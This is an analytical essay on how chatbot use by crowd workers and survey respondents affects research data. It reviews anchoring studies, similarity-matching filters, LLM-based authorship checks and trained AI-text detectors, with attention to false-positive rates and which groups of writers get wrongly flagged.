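Schroeder et al. and Choi et al. attribute their results to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But the model may instead have helped people find the right answer. Choi et al. reply that the suggestions must have caused the extra agreement because nothing else changed between the two settings. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because good suggestions would increase agreement too.

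To distinguish help from anchoring, researchers need correct answers from people who haven't seen the suggestions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had such answers for a fact-checking task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They gave separate groups of about 72 Prolific workers different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker, and focused on 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right about 60% of the time.

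Workers without help were right 71% of the time on the sentences that the AI judged correctly, while those who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time. On the sentences it got wrong, the same assistance made workers significantly less accurate. The two effects roughly canceled out, so overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Workers did better when they saw only search results and quoted evidence they could check, without an AI verdict to copy. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), likewise found that people given incorrect AI explanations did worse than people given none.

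Suggestions also helped in a task much closer to ordinary annotation. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggested labels for social media posts labelled them more accurately, agreed more with each other, and corrected many of the model's errors.

How well people catch errors depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Prolific workers to check company emissions figures that were presented as AI-extracted but contained errors the researchers had planted. Workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes people would have made without them.

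Schroeder and colleagues' task was more subjective, and unassisted workers agreed with each other only to a low or medium degree. GPT-4 may sometimes have applied the definitions better than these workers did. Assistance did not significantly change the failure rate on comprehension questions, but those questions used quotes on which nearly everyone had agreed in a preliminary test, so they couldn't show whether judgment improved on the disputed quotes, where suggestions could change it most. Higher agreement among assisted workers can't show that either, because they had all seen the same suggestions.

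The argument that the model helped people is convincing when a question has a correct answer and an independent check shows that people became more accurate. Even then, their answers can be used as correct labels but not as a baseline for human performance. On the 1,918 sentences in Jain and colleagues' test set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%. If workers had copied every AI verdict, the labels would have been more accurate, but the data would no longer have shown the gap of almost 13 points between people and the AI.

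Researchers can avoid some of this problem by collecting a human judgment before showing annotators the model's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that classifies what texts reveal about their speakers, does this and cites both anchoring studies as the reason. The first answer can still serve as a baseline even if the annotator later changes it.

### Open suggestions and secret copying

The people in these experiments received suggestions openly and could reject them. A worker who pastes each question into a chatbot and always selects its answer may therefore shift the labels further than the experiments indicate. Trials of ways to discourage AI use come closer to this situation because they involve workers who chose to consult a model.

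Those workers are not a random sample. Beck and colleagues found that people with favorable attitudes to AI accepted more of its errors. If such people are also more likely to use a chatbot secretly, they will probably follow it more closely than the average participant in an experiment. Some may also be careless, and would have given poor answers even without a chatbot. Deleting their answers removes the copying, but doesn't reveal what the same people would have said if they had been careful.

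Secret copying could also have a smaller effect than visible suggestions. Some workers may consult a chatbot only when they are stuck, or use one that disagrees with the model under test. In most studies, only some workers copy, whereas everyone in an assisted group saw the suggestions.

When researchers combine several answers by majority vote, even a small share of copiers can cause a larger error. In the invented survey, where a model supplied 10% of the answers, option M's share rose from 40% to 46%. With five independent workers per item, the chance that a majority chooses M would rise from 32% to 43%. Voting would therefore nearly double the error, from 6 percentage points to 11.

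Voting instead reduces the effect of copying on a label that hardly anyone would choose. If only 5% of people would pick the label unaided, the same amount of copying raises its share of individual answers to 14.5%, but raises its chance of winning a majority only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

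## Tests on answers written before chatbots: matching against pre-generated model answers

Even without an experiment like Schroeder and colleagues', researchers can be nearly certain that people wrote any answers collected before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Running a resemblance filter on these answers shows how often it wrongly flags human answers and whose answers it tends to flag.

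### How direct matching works

The most literal resemblance filter compares each answer with a model's answers to the same question. Dapeng Zhang, Marina Katoh and Weiping Pei built one for *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*. They first put each open-ended survey question to four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-Mini) at five temperatures, producing 20 reference answers per question. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, so a model gives almost the same answer every time at 0 and more varied answers at 1.

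Twenty pre-generated model answers may be enough for matching, because models tend to give similar answers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, compared model text with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT and found the model text more uniform.

The next step turns every text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows u and v point the same way:

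cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |u| is the length of arrow u. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows in the same direction score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and arrows more than 90 degrees apart score below 0.

Each survey answer then has 20 scores, one per reference answer. The filter keeps the highest and flags the answer if that score exceeds a threshold. Using the highest score makes sense for catching copied text, which only has to match one reference, but it also gives an honest answer 20 chances to exceed the threshold.

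### What the filter flagged in 2021

Zhang, Katoh and Pei ran the filter on three surveys from 2021 and three from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the share of answers flagged at three thresholds when the model's reference answers came from a prompt that contained only the survey question.

| Survey | Recruited through | Answers | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App users, June 2021 | Reddit, Craigslist | 170 | 15.88% | 1.18% | 0% |
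| Non-users of the app, June 2021 | Reddit, Craigslist | 313 | 7.35% | 1.92% | 0.32% |
| Crowdsourcing, September 2021 | MTurk | 160 | 13.12% | 1.25% | 0% |
| **All 2021 answers** | | 643 | 11.04% | 1.56% | 0.16% |
| Energy, July 2023 | MTurk | 1,166 | 6.09% | 2.23% | 1.29% |
| Software, March 2024 | Prolific | 198 | 14.65% | 2.53% | 0% |
| Cybercrime, June 2024 | MTurk | 520 | 15.74% | 13.82% | 4.80% |
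| **All later answers** | | 1,884 | 9.66% | 5.46% | 2.12% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the filter flagged 11.04% of the 2021 answers and 9.66% of the later ones, so the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a negative contamination rate. At this threshold, the filter mostly measures how much human-written answers to a given question resemble a model's. The share flagged varied from 7% to 16% among the 2021 surveys alone.

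Applying the 0.7 threshold to the 2021 data would delete 71 answers, all written by people, and leave a human baseline with no scores above 0.7.

Stricter thresholds work much better. At 0.8, the filter flagged 1.56% of the 2021 answers and 5.46% of the later ones. If it wrongly flagged human answers at the same rate in the later surveys as in 2021, about 4% of the later answers were model-written, or more if the filter missed some. At 0.9, the rates were 0.16% and 2.12%, so most of the later answers it flagged were probably model-written.

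The data justify only "probably", because the 0.16% false-flag rate comes from one answer out of 643. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%. The filter flagged 40 later answers at this threshold, and people might have written about 3 of them at the 0.16% rate, or as many as 16 at the 0.9% rate.

The share of answers flagged also depends on the reference answers. In a second version, Zhang, Katoh and Pei told the models which sentiment to express, which made the references more varied. At a threshold of 0.8, this raised the share of 2021 answers flagged from 1.56% to 4.20%, but the share of later answers only from 5.46% to 6.26%. People could have written all the extra answers flagged in the later surveys, because references that express a wider range of opinions resemble more of the opinions people hold.

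### Why the before-and-after comparison is not clean

The later surveys also differ from the earlier ones in topic and recruitment. Two of the three 2021 surveys recruited through Reddit and Craigslist, while all the later ones used MTurk or Prolific. Answers in the energy survey were on average less than half as long as those in any of the 2021 surveys. Short answers have less in common with a chatbot's full sentences, which may explain why that survey had the lowest flag rate, 0.7.

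Most of the increase comes from the cybercrime survey, which supplied 72 of the 103 later answers flagged at 0.8. Without it, the later rate is 2.3%, not far above the 2021 rate of 1.56%.

There is some reason to think that workers on the cybercrime survey did copy. About 82 of its answers scored above 0.7, and 72 of those scored above 0.8. Among the 2021 app users, 27 answers scored above 0.7 and only 2 above 0.8. Few honest answers seem to remain as the threshold rises, whereas the cybercrime survey has many very close matches. One of them, at 0.95, opens by saying that AI systems are becoming "more prevalent" and that protecting internet users is "crucial".

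But the wording of the question may also have contributed to the high scores. The question was whether protecting people from cyberbullying by AI is as important as protecting them from cyberbullying by humans. The models' reference answers repeat most of that wording, so a person who restated the question before agreeing with it would also score well. Nobody has a set of answers to this question from 2021, so we can't tell how high honest answers would score.

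Matching also missed what may be the most blatant chatbot answer in the data. One worker submitted a reply that began "I'd be glad to assist" and asked for the question, which the worker had apparently not pasted in. The reply scored −0.07. Zhang, Katoh and Pei reasonably suggest also checking answers with very low scores, which are often irrelevant.

### Asking a model who wrote the answer

In the same paper, the researchers also tried a simpler test. They showed each answer to a model and asked whether an AI had written it. This test included a fourth survey from 2021, about smart home devices, which they had left out of the matching. The table shows the share of answers each model classified as AI-generated.

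| Model asked | 2021 surveys, average | Energy, 2023 | Software, 2024 | Cybercrime, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 6.16% | 48.71% | 18.18% | 24.76% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 9.93% | 58.58% | 28.79% | 28.46% |
| GPT-4o | 41.20% | 51.74% | 49.49% | 66.59% |
| GPT-4 | 42.25% | 32.08% | 62.12% | 66.77% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the more capable models, classified more than 40% of the 2021 answers as AI-written. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest false positive rate, so Zhang, Katoh and Pei treated it as the best detector. It flagged an average of 30.55% of answers in the three later surveys. This is the source of the often-cited figure that AI wrote about 30% of survey answers after 2022. People sometimes attribute that figure to the matching method, which flagged between 2% and 10% depending on the threshold.

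The 30% figure is hard to defend as an estimate of contamination. It is an unweighted average of the three surveys, and pooling all the answers gives 39%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's false positive rate also varied widely, from 1.18% among the app users to 13.91% in the smart-home survey. A low false positive rate is not enough to make a detector good, since a program that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero.

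GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged the most AI text in the energy survey, but GPT-4 flagged the least there. GPT-4's rate for that survey was lower than its rate for any of the 2021 surveys, so correcting it for false positives would again give a negative number. Direct matching flagged 2.23% of the same energy answers at 0.8, while GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 48.71%, so at least one of these methods is badly wrong about that survey.

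A later test used both human and model answers whose authorship was known. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) took human answers to three surveys from 2017 to 2019, on PhD students, researchers' use of social media, and mental health in the technology industry. They had models polish those answers, write new ones from the question alone, or imitate a particular respondent through the whole survey.

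The tests measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.41 and 0.63 when asked whether a text was AI-written. On answers that a model had written outright, the easiest case for most detectors, it scored between 0.45 and 0.49. A cruder method, which only measures how predictable the words are, scored between 0.78 and 0.93 on the same answers. Another model might do better, but a researcher should not delete anyone's answer because a chatbot labeled it AI-written.

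### A 10% cut-off with no human comparison group

Stafford, Preston and Pike (2024), in *Participant Use of Artificial Intelligence in Online Focus Groups*, describe matching without older answers to check against. In May and June 2023, they ran twelve Zoom discussions about how hunger and fullness affect people's feelings about their bodies. Some participants had an eating disorder, some a gastric disorder and some neither. Of the 78 participants, 42 typed an answer to at least one of the six main questions into the chat box, and some of these answers sounded like ChatGPT.

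The answers were too short for AI-text detectors, so Stafford and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT and compared the texts letter by letter. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Borg and Sariyar (2022), in *strcmp*, the documentation for the software function that the team used, give the conversion to a similarity score:

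similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text

Turning "hungry" into "angry" takes two edits, so their similarity is 1 − 2/6, or 67%. The measure compares only spelling, so "hungry" and "starving" have a similarity of zero even though their meanings are close.

Stafford and colleagues averaged each person's similarity scores and treated anyone above 10% as a likely LLM user. They took the threshold from the *British Medical Journal*, which uses 10% text similarity as a sign that a submitted paper duplicates an earlier one. Nine of the 42 people averaged above 10%. The highest-scoring answers from those nine had similarities between 12.85% and 17.31%.

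They acknowledge that 10% seems low and give four reasons for it. They didn't know which model or prompts the participants had used, participants seemed to have pasted only parts of ChatGPT's answers, and a model gives a different answer each time. These reasons explain well why a copied answer might get a low score, but they don't show whether an honest answer would score even lower, which it must for a cut-off to work.

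Honest answers could easily exceed 10% similarity. The unrelated sentences "i feel tired" and "my dog is old" score 15% because they share two spaces and a final "d" in the same order. A journal's 10% threshold refers to overlap between papers and has no obvious connection to this measure.

The similarity score also depends on length. If ChatGPT's answer is ten times as long as the participant's, at least nine-tenths of its characters must be deleted to make the two match, so the similarity can't exceed 10% even if the participant copied every word. A three-word answer is therefore practically safe from suspicion, and the filter tends to flag people who write at length, whether or not they had help.

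A comparison group would have made the result much easier to interpret. Other people could have typed answers to the same six questions under supervision, and the team could have scored them against the same ChatGPT texts. Nine people out of 42 exceeding the cut-off would be strong evidence of AI use if only 2% of the comparison group had exceeded it, but no evidence if 20% had. The comparison group would have to include people with eating disorders, because those who have been through treatment may well have learned phrases that ChatGPT also uses, such as "self-care" and "listening to my body".

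The suspicion was sensible. Six of the nine people were in the same focus group. One flagged answer includes the disclaimer that "everyone's experience may be different", which is odd because the question was about the participant's own experience. Several use American spellings, although participants had to live in the UK, while others use the British "signalling" and "practising". One participant, whom the paper doesn't identify as one of the nine, produced a polished 37-word answer 21 seconds after the question, twice the average speed for copying out a sentence. These details are better evidence than the similarity scores. Stafford and colleagues don't claim certainty, and they warn that removing suspect answers risks "cherry picking" the data.

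### Setting the threshold on old text

Studies of peer review have done this more carefully. Some conferences publish the reviews that researchers write of each other's papers, so large collections exist from before ChatGPT. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a model review each paper, compared the embeddings of its review and the submitted review, and flagged close matches. They chose in advance what share of pre-ChatGPT reviews they were willing to flag, and set the similarity threshold accordingly.

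With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the filter caught between 82% and 89% of reviews by GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, and wrongly flagged 1.0% to 1.3% of the human reviews held back for testing. With a target of 0.1%, it caught 60% to 64%. The researchers could measure detection because they had generated the model reviews themselves, so these rates apply to the models and prompts they chose. Peer reviews are much longer than survey answers and discuss a particular paper, so a matching filter has far more to compare.

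Even so, reviews that people wrote before chatbots make many of the same points as models' reviews. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) split reviews into separate claims and matched each one to the closest claim in several AI reviews of the same paper. The typical similarity was about 0.73 for AI reviews and 0.64 for human reviews from 2021 and 2022.

*Sem-Detect* combines these similarities with measures of writing style to sort reviews into human-written, AI-generated, and human-written but polished by a model. It labeled only 0.66% of the old human reviews AI-generated, but it labeled 35% polished. A conference that discarded reviews in both categories would lose more than a third of its honest reviewers.

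### What old answers can calibrate, and how they age

Researchers can use answers written before chatbots to measure the bias a filter creates, as well as its false positive rate at every possible threshold. They can run the filter on the old answers, delete the ones it flags, and see how far the average moves. Since no model wrote any of those answers, the entire change is bias from the filter. None of these studies reports this measurement.

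The old answers must be to the same question or a very similar one. The 2021 surveys show how much flag rates can differ even between two groups recruited in the same month through the same sites. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit in a detector that compares each respondent with five people known to be human, using signs such as unusually even answer lengths and a reluctance to skip optional questions. It worked noticeably worse when the five people came from a different survey. But researchers mostly ask new questions, and many current ones, including the one about AI cyberbullying, would have made little sense to people in 2021.

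A collection of old answers may also leave out some kinds of people. Wang and colleagues kept only respondents who had written at least 80 characters, which reduced the social media survey from 5,292 people to 1,596. A false positive rate measured on those 1,596 is weak evidence of how often the test would wrongly flag people who answer in two words.

Detection can also weaken as models change. When Duarte and colleagues tested *Sem-Detect* on reviews by models it had not encountered in training, the share of AI reviews it recognised fell from 91% to 67%. The false positive rate on old reviews cannot reveal this drop, because neither the reviews nor the filter has changed. A researcher can generate new reference answers with the chatbots that workers now use, but then has to run the old human answers through the filter again. Those answers may resemble the new models' answers more than they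 did GPT-3.5's, so the same threshold, such as 0.8, could flag a different share of them.

People's writing changes too, and if they pick up phrases from chatbots, a false positive rate measured on answers from 2021 will be too low for answers written today. The only way to fix this is to collect new answers from people who demonstrably have no access to a chatbot while answering. Stafford and colleagues suggest running the same study in person and comparing the findings with the online ones. An in-person study costs much more than rerunning a filter on old answers, and people may answer questions about their bodies differently with a researcher in the room.

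## Trained text detectors: what they estimate and whom they wrongly flag

A trained text detector has learned from other texts what model writing usually looks like, and the score it gives an answer depends on how much the answer resembles that writing. Unlike a matching filter, it doesn't need a model's answers to the same question, so a researcher can score a single answer without seeing any model output.

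### How a detector learns resemblance

The developer collects texts written by people and texts written by models, and labels each one. The detector, often a small language model, takes a text and produces a score between 0 (human) and 1 (model). A training program compares the score with the label, slightly adjusts the numbers inside the detector to reduce the error, and repeats this for many texts.

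After enough training, the score for a text x comes close to

score = π·m(x) / [π·m(x) + (1 − π)·h(x)]

Here m(x) is the chance that the models in the training data would write x, h(x) is the chance that the people whose writing is in it would, and π is the model-written share of the training data. A text scores high if it is much more typical of those models than of those people. Text that a person wrote will also score high if its style is common among the models and rare among the people.

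The score also differs from the chance that a model wrote a particular survey answer. That chance depends on the survey's contamination rate, whereas π depends on how many texts of each kind the developer happened to collect.

Some detectors don't need labeled examples and instead measure how predictable each word is to a language model. *Style as a Confound* (2026) includes several of these in its comparison of 13 public detectors on academic English by non-native writers. They are also resemblance filters, because a text is predictable to a model when its words are similar to those the model would be likely to generate.

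### Estimating AI use on MTurk

The best-known estimate of AI use in crowd work comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023). Around June 1, 2023, the team paid MTurk workers a dollar each to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. The task came from a 2019 study of how information gets lost as people retell it, so the team already had summaries that people had certainly written.

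They collected 48 summaries from 44 workers and kept 46 after removing duplicates. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified only six of ten summaries that they had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector. The human-written training examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 good summaries from the older study. The model-written examples were 320 summaries of the same abstracts, which ChatGPT wrote from the instructions the workers had received. The detector was right 99% of the time on summaries held back from training, and 97% of the time when the test used only abstracts left out of training.

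The detector classified 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written with a cut-off of 50%, and 15 (33%) with a cut-off of 98%. The paper's widely quoted range of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs and is not a confidence interval. The 95% intervals are wider, at 31–61% for the lower cut-off and 20–45% for the higher one.

The 98% cut-off is less strict than it sounds because models wrote 69% of the training examples. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate for that mixture, the formula above gives a summary scoring exactly 98% a 92% chance of being model-written when models wrote a third of the workers' summaries, and only a 54% chance when they wrote one in twenty.

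The team checked the detector against keystroke records. It cleared all five workers who had typed their summaries without pasting anything. This is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 20% of human summaries would clear all five about a third of the time. A more informative check covered thirteen workers who had pasted something but whose summaries had little text in common with the abstract, so they had probably pasted from somewhere else. The detector flagged ten of them.

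### The larger studies on Prolific

The team and several new colleagues repeated the task on Prolific that July, with 161 workers and no instructions about AI. A new detector classified 33.3% of the summaries as AI-written. The results appear in Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. (A 2023 preprint of the paper gives 168 workers.)

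They also tried a correction similar to Rogan and Gladen's, which gave 35.4%. The correction raised the estimate because it used error rates from the detector's training data, where it made very few false flags. Those rates may be too optimistic for the new summaries. The human examples from 2019 were around 1,024, 512 or 256 characters long. The new workers had to write at least 100 words, as did the models under one of the two prompts that produced the AI examples, so the detector may have partly learned to tell short summaries from long ones.

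Copying behavior gives a rough check on the detector. It flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had copied and pasted text, and 9% of the rest. A difference that large would be unlikely if the detector had only been picking out people with a polished style. Some of the workers behind the flagged 9% may have retyped a chatbot's answer from another screen. If none did, the false positive rate was 9%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would lower the estimate of AI use from 33% to about 28%.

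GPTZero flagged 28.5% of the same summaries. Agreement between two detectors is weaker evidence for the estimate than it seems, because both may wrongly flag the same people.

Removing the flagged summaries would also have changed how well people appeared to summarize. In a second study, the flagged summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, and the others kept 31%. The right human baseline is 31% if a model wrote every flagged summary, but higher if careful people wrote some of them. The flagged summaries also resembled each other much more than the others did. This would be expected if a chatbot wrote them, but a detector that looks for a chatbot's typical style would select similar texts no matter who wrote them.

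### The prevention trial

That second study was a randomised trial of ways to discourage AI use. Veselovsky and colleagues divided 720 Prolific workers among nine groups, each given one of two requests or none, and one of two obstacles or none. The indirect request asked workers to summarise the abstract in their own words. The direct one told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and said that the researchers would be monitoring them. One obstacle showed the abstract as an image so that workers couldn't copy its text, and the other disabled copy and paste.

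The table shows the estimated share of AI-written summaries in each group, which is the average of the detector's scores.

| | No obstacle | Abstract as image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle reduced the estimate by about 42%. The indirect request had no significant effect on its own.

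Since the groups were assigned at random, the measures almost certainly caused the drop in scores. But the outcome is the detector's output, so the trial alone can't show how much of the drop came from fewer people using a chatbot. Workers who received the direct request also kept fewer keywords, even among the summaries that the detector classified as human. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that these workers avoided reusing the abstract's phrases. A request that changes how honest people write can also change their scores.

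The detector's errors could also make the benefit look smaller than it was. If 9 percentage points of every estimate came from wrongly flagged people, which is consistent with the pasting check, then AI use fell from 18.6% to 6.9%, a reduction of 63%.

The trial had two other measures of AI use, and both fell. One was how many workers admitted it afterwards, when the researchers had promised that an honest answer would not affect their pay. Admissions fell from 15.8% with no request or obstacle to 3.0% with a direct request alone, while the detector's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Either many people ignored the request and then lied about it, or the detector flagged many honest summaries. Lying was certainly common, since only 11 of the 31 workers caught by stricter evidence, such as an impossibly fast answer, admitted using AI.

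That stricter evidence, the third measure, relied partly on blank lines that ChatGPT's website could add to copied text. When the researchers disabled copy and paste, this measure fell from 10.9% to 1.2%. Part of that fall reflects lost evidence, because disabling copy and paste removes this clue even if people still use a chatbot.

Together, the three measures probably reduce AI use, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. One of the obstacles is out of date because chatbots can now read images. Haycraft Mee (2026), in *Introducing authenticity checks*, reports that clear reminders cut AI use by 61% in Prolific's own tests.

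### How accurate detectors are now

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and a free one, RoBERTa, built to recognize text from a much older model. They used 1,992 human texts from before 2020. Half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four AI models wrote texts of similar length on the same topics.

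At a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human texts, OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. RoBERTa flagged 95% of them, which makes it useless at that setting. Pangram missed between 1% and 3% of the AI texts, depending on the model that wrote them.

Jabarian and Imas also tested texts under 50 words, which are closer to what crowd workers write. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of very short product reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews, but no blogs or news. GPTZero's rates for the reviews were 3.0% and 3.3%. OriginalityAI rejected some of the texts as too short to judge, so the researchers left it out. The test had only about 160 human texts, so one or two mistakes could produce any of these rates. Some of the short AI texts were also unusually easy to recognize, including one in which a chatbot declined to write a joke.

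Jabarian and Imas propose starting from a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate a user will accept. They set each detector's threshold to stay below the cap and then compare how much AI text the detectors miss. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of AI texts, and OriginalityAI missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of them, because its false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold they tried and it could stay below the cap only by flagging nothing.

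The cap helps protect a human baseline. Under the worst-case formula in Bethlehem's work on survey refusals, a false positive rate of 0.5% can move the human average by at most 0.07 standard deviations. But the researcher has to measure that rate on the kind of answer being filtered. In Jabarian and Imas's collection, a 0.5% cap allows ten false flags. If all ten fell on the 100 restaurant reviews, the detector would remove a tenth of those reviews.

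Newer tests of long texts are even more favorable. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. But when Epoch AI had models imitate a particular author, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations.

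The lowest published false positive rate is for Pangram 4, released in 2026. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports a rate of 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000 documents, from the company's own benchmarks. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the test used a million samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web text.

Independent results make a very low false-positive rate plausible for documents of that kind. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two, while an openly available detector flagged 1,593. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the next version, Pangram 4.1, flagged 0.00% of fully human documents and recognized 96.7% of fully AI-written ones. The same paper found that the strongest general-purpose models also rarely label human writing as AI-written when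 asked who wrote a document, and that accuracy rises steeply with a model's general ability. So the poor results Wang and colleagues got from gpt-oss-120b don't apply to every chatbot.

### Whether these figures cover short crowd answers

Very few of these tests used anything like a survey answer. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour et al., 2026), Pangram's documentation for an earlier version of its detector, says the detector is meant for long-form writing in complete sentences. Pangram has also enforced a minimum of 50 words, because a suspicious word such as "delve" means little without its context. The human answers in Huang and colleagues' survey data were, on average, far shorter than that.

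Huang and colleagues at the survey organisation NORC trained their detector on such answers. They asked survey panel members about policy issues and AI, put the same questions to four models, and gave the detector both the question and the answer. It was right 99% of the time. On answers to technical medical questions, its accuracy fell to between the high 80s and the mid-90s, while several commercial detectors were right only 50% to 75% of the time. Those results date from May 2025, and newer detectors may do better.

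Haycraft Mee reports that Prolific's authenticity check, which does cover free-text answers, had a precision of 98.7% and a false positive rate of 0.6% in the company's internal testing. The check looks for 15 kinds of behavior, such as pasting and switching tabs. It ignores the wording, so it isn't a resemblance filter and shouldn't flag honest workers for writing like a chatbot.

The precision figure won't hold in every study, because it depends on the share of answers a model wrote. If both numbers come from the same test, that share must have been at least 31%, since precision could not otherwise be so high with 0.6% of human answers wrongly flagged. In a study where a model wrote only 1% of the answers, precision would be at most 63%, even if the check caught every model-written answer.

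The table summarizes the main false positive rates and what they cover.

| Detector | Tested by | Human texts | False positive rate | Short crowd answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 2025 | Jabarian and Imas | Novels, news, blogs, résumés, reviews | 0% overall; up to 2.5% under 50 words | Short reviews and blogs only |
| GPTZero, 2025 | Jabarian and Imas | Same | 0.7% overall; up to 3.3% under 50 words | Short reviews and blogs only |
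| Pangram 3.3, GPTZero | Epoch AI | 495 passages by well-known writers | 0% | No |
| Pangram 4 | The company | One million English web texts | 0.0041% | No |
| Pangram 4 | Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 web pages | 0.01% | No |
| NORC's detector | Huang and colleagues | Survey answers | About 1–2%, depending on education | Yes |
| Prolific's check | The company | Free-text answers | 0.6% | Yes, but it ignores the text |

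The same company's detector can have very different false positive rates in different tests. OriginalityAI flagged 9.24% of human texts in Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), 0.1% in Jabarian and Imas's test, and 4% in Epoch AI's. Both the product and the texts changed between tests. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a study of detection in short texts, found that false positive rates at a single threshold varied widely across kinds of writing. It recommends against making decisions about individuals based only on a short-text detector.

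### Non-native writers and other groups

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that the detectors of the time often flagged essays by non-native English writers as AI-written. Many early detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple sentences, which are easy to predict.

The best current detectors seem to have largely fixed this problem for essays. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 non-native essays from Liang's study. They also warn that developers can easily train on public benchmarks, and these essays have been public for years. In a larger comparison, also by Pangram, the detector flagged 0.02% of non-native texts of at least 300 words and no native ones. Turnitin, which many universities use, flagged 1.4% of the non-native texts and 1.3% of the native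 ones.

These results don't carry over to other languages. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, a detector wrongly flagged 76 of every 1,000 human passages at its original threshold. Resetting the threshold with a separate sample of local human writing reduced this to 8, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 37. Researchers could reset a detector's threshold the same way for a survey question if they can collect some supervised answers to it.

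Huang and colleagues compared their detector's error rates on survey answers across race, sex, age and education. The main difference was by education. The detector misclassified about 2% of people with postgraduate degrees, twice the rate for other groups. The answers it wrongly flagged were longer, had a higher reading level and repeated more words from the question. In a study that compares human and model reasoning, these may be some of the strongest human answers.

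Comparing demographic groups can miss the people who matter most for a human baseline, those who write most like a model. A detector could flag men and women equally often, and graduates and non-graduates equally often, and still remove these writers from each group, since no demographic category identifies them.

The average false positive rate does limit how badly a filter can treat them:

highest possible rate in a group = overall false positive rate / group's share of people

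If 5% of people write very much like a model and the overall false positive rate is 1%, the filter may wrongly flag up to 20% of them. With Prolific's rate of 0.6% and a group making up 2% of people, the limit is 30%. But if Pangram 4's rate of 0.0041% held for survey answers, a group making up 1% of people would lose at most about one member in 240, and the bias would be negligible in nearly every study.

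A detector's false positive rate may not hold for survey answers. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives the company's internal rates by type of text, which range from zero for movie scripts and political speeches to 0.23% for recipes. Masrour and colleagues warn that detectors are more likely to wrongly flag lists, instructions and templated writing. Surveys sometimes ask for this kind of writing, such as a list of three reasons or a description of the steps someone took.

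### When people start to write like models

The formula for a detector's score includes h(x), the chance that a person would write text x. Developers often estimate h(x) from writing that predates chatbots, so a detector may give higher scores to honest people who have since picked up writing habits from chatbots.

Some evidence suggests that this is happening. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in spoken English after its release. Speech is useful evidence because people seldom copy what they say from a chatbot, although some speakers may read from a chatbot-written script.

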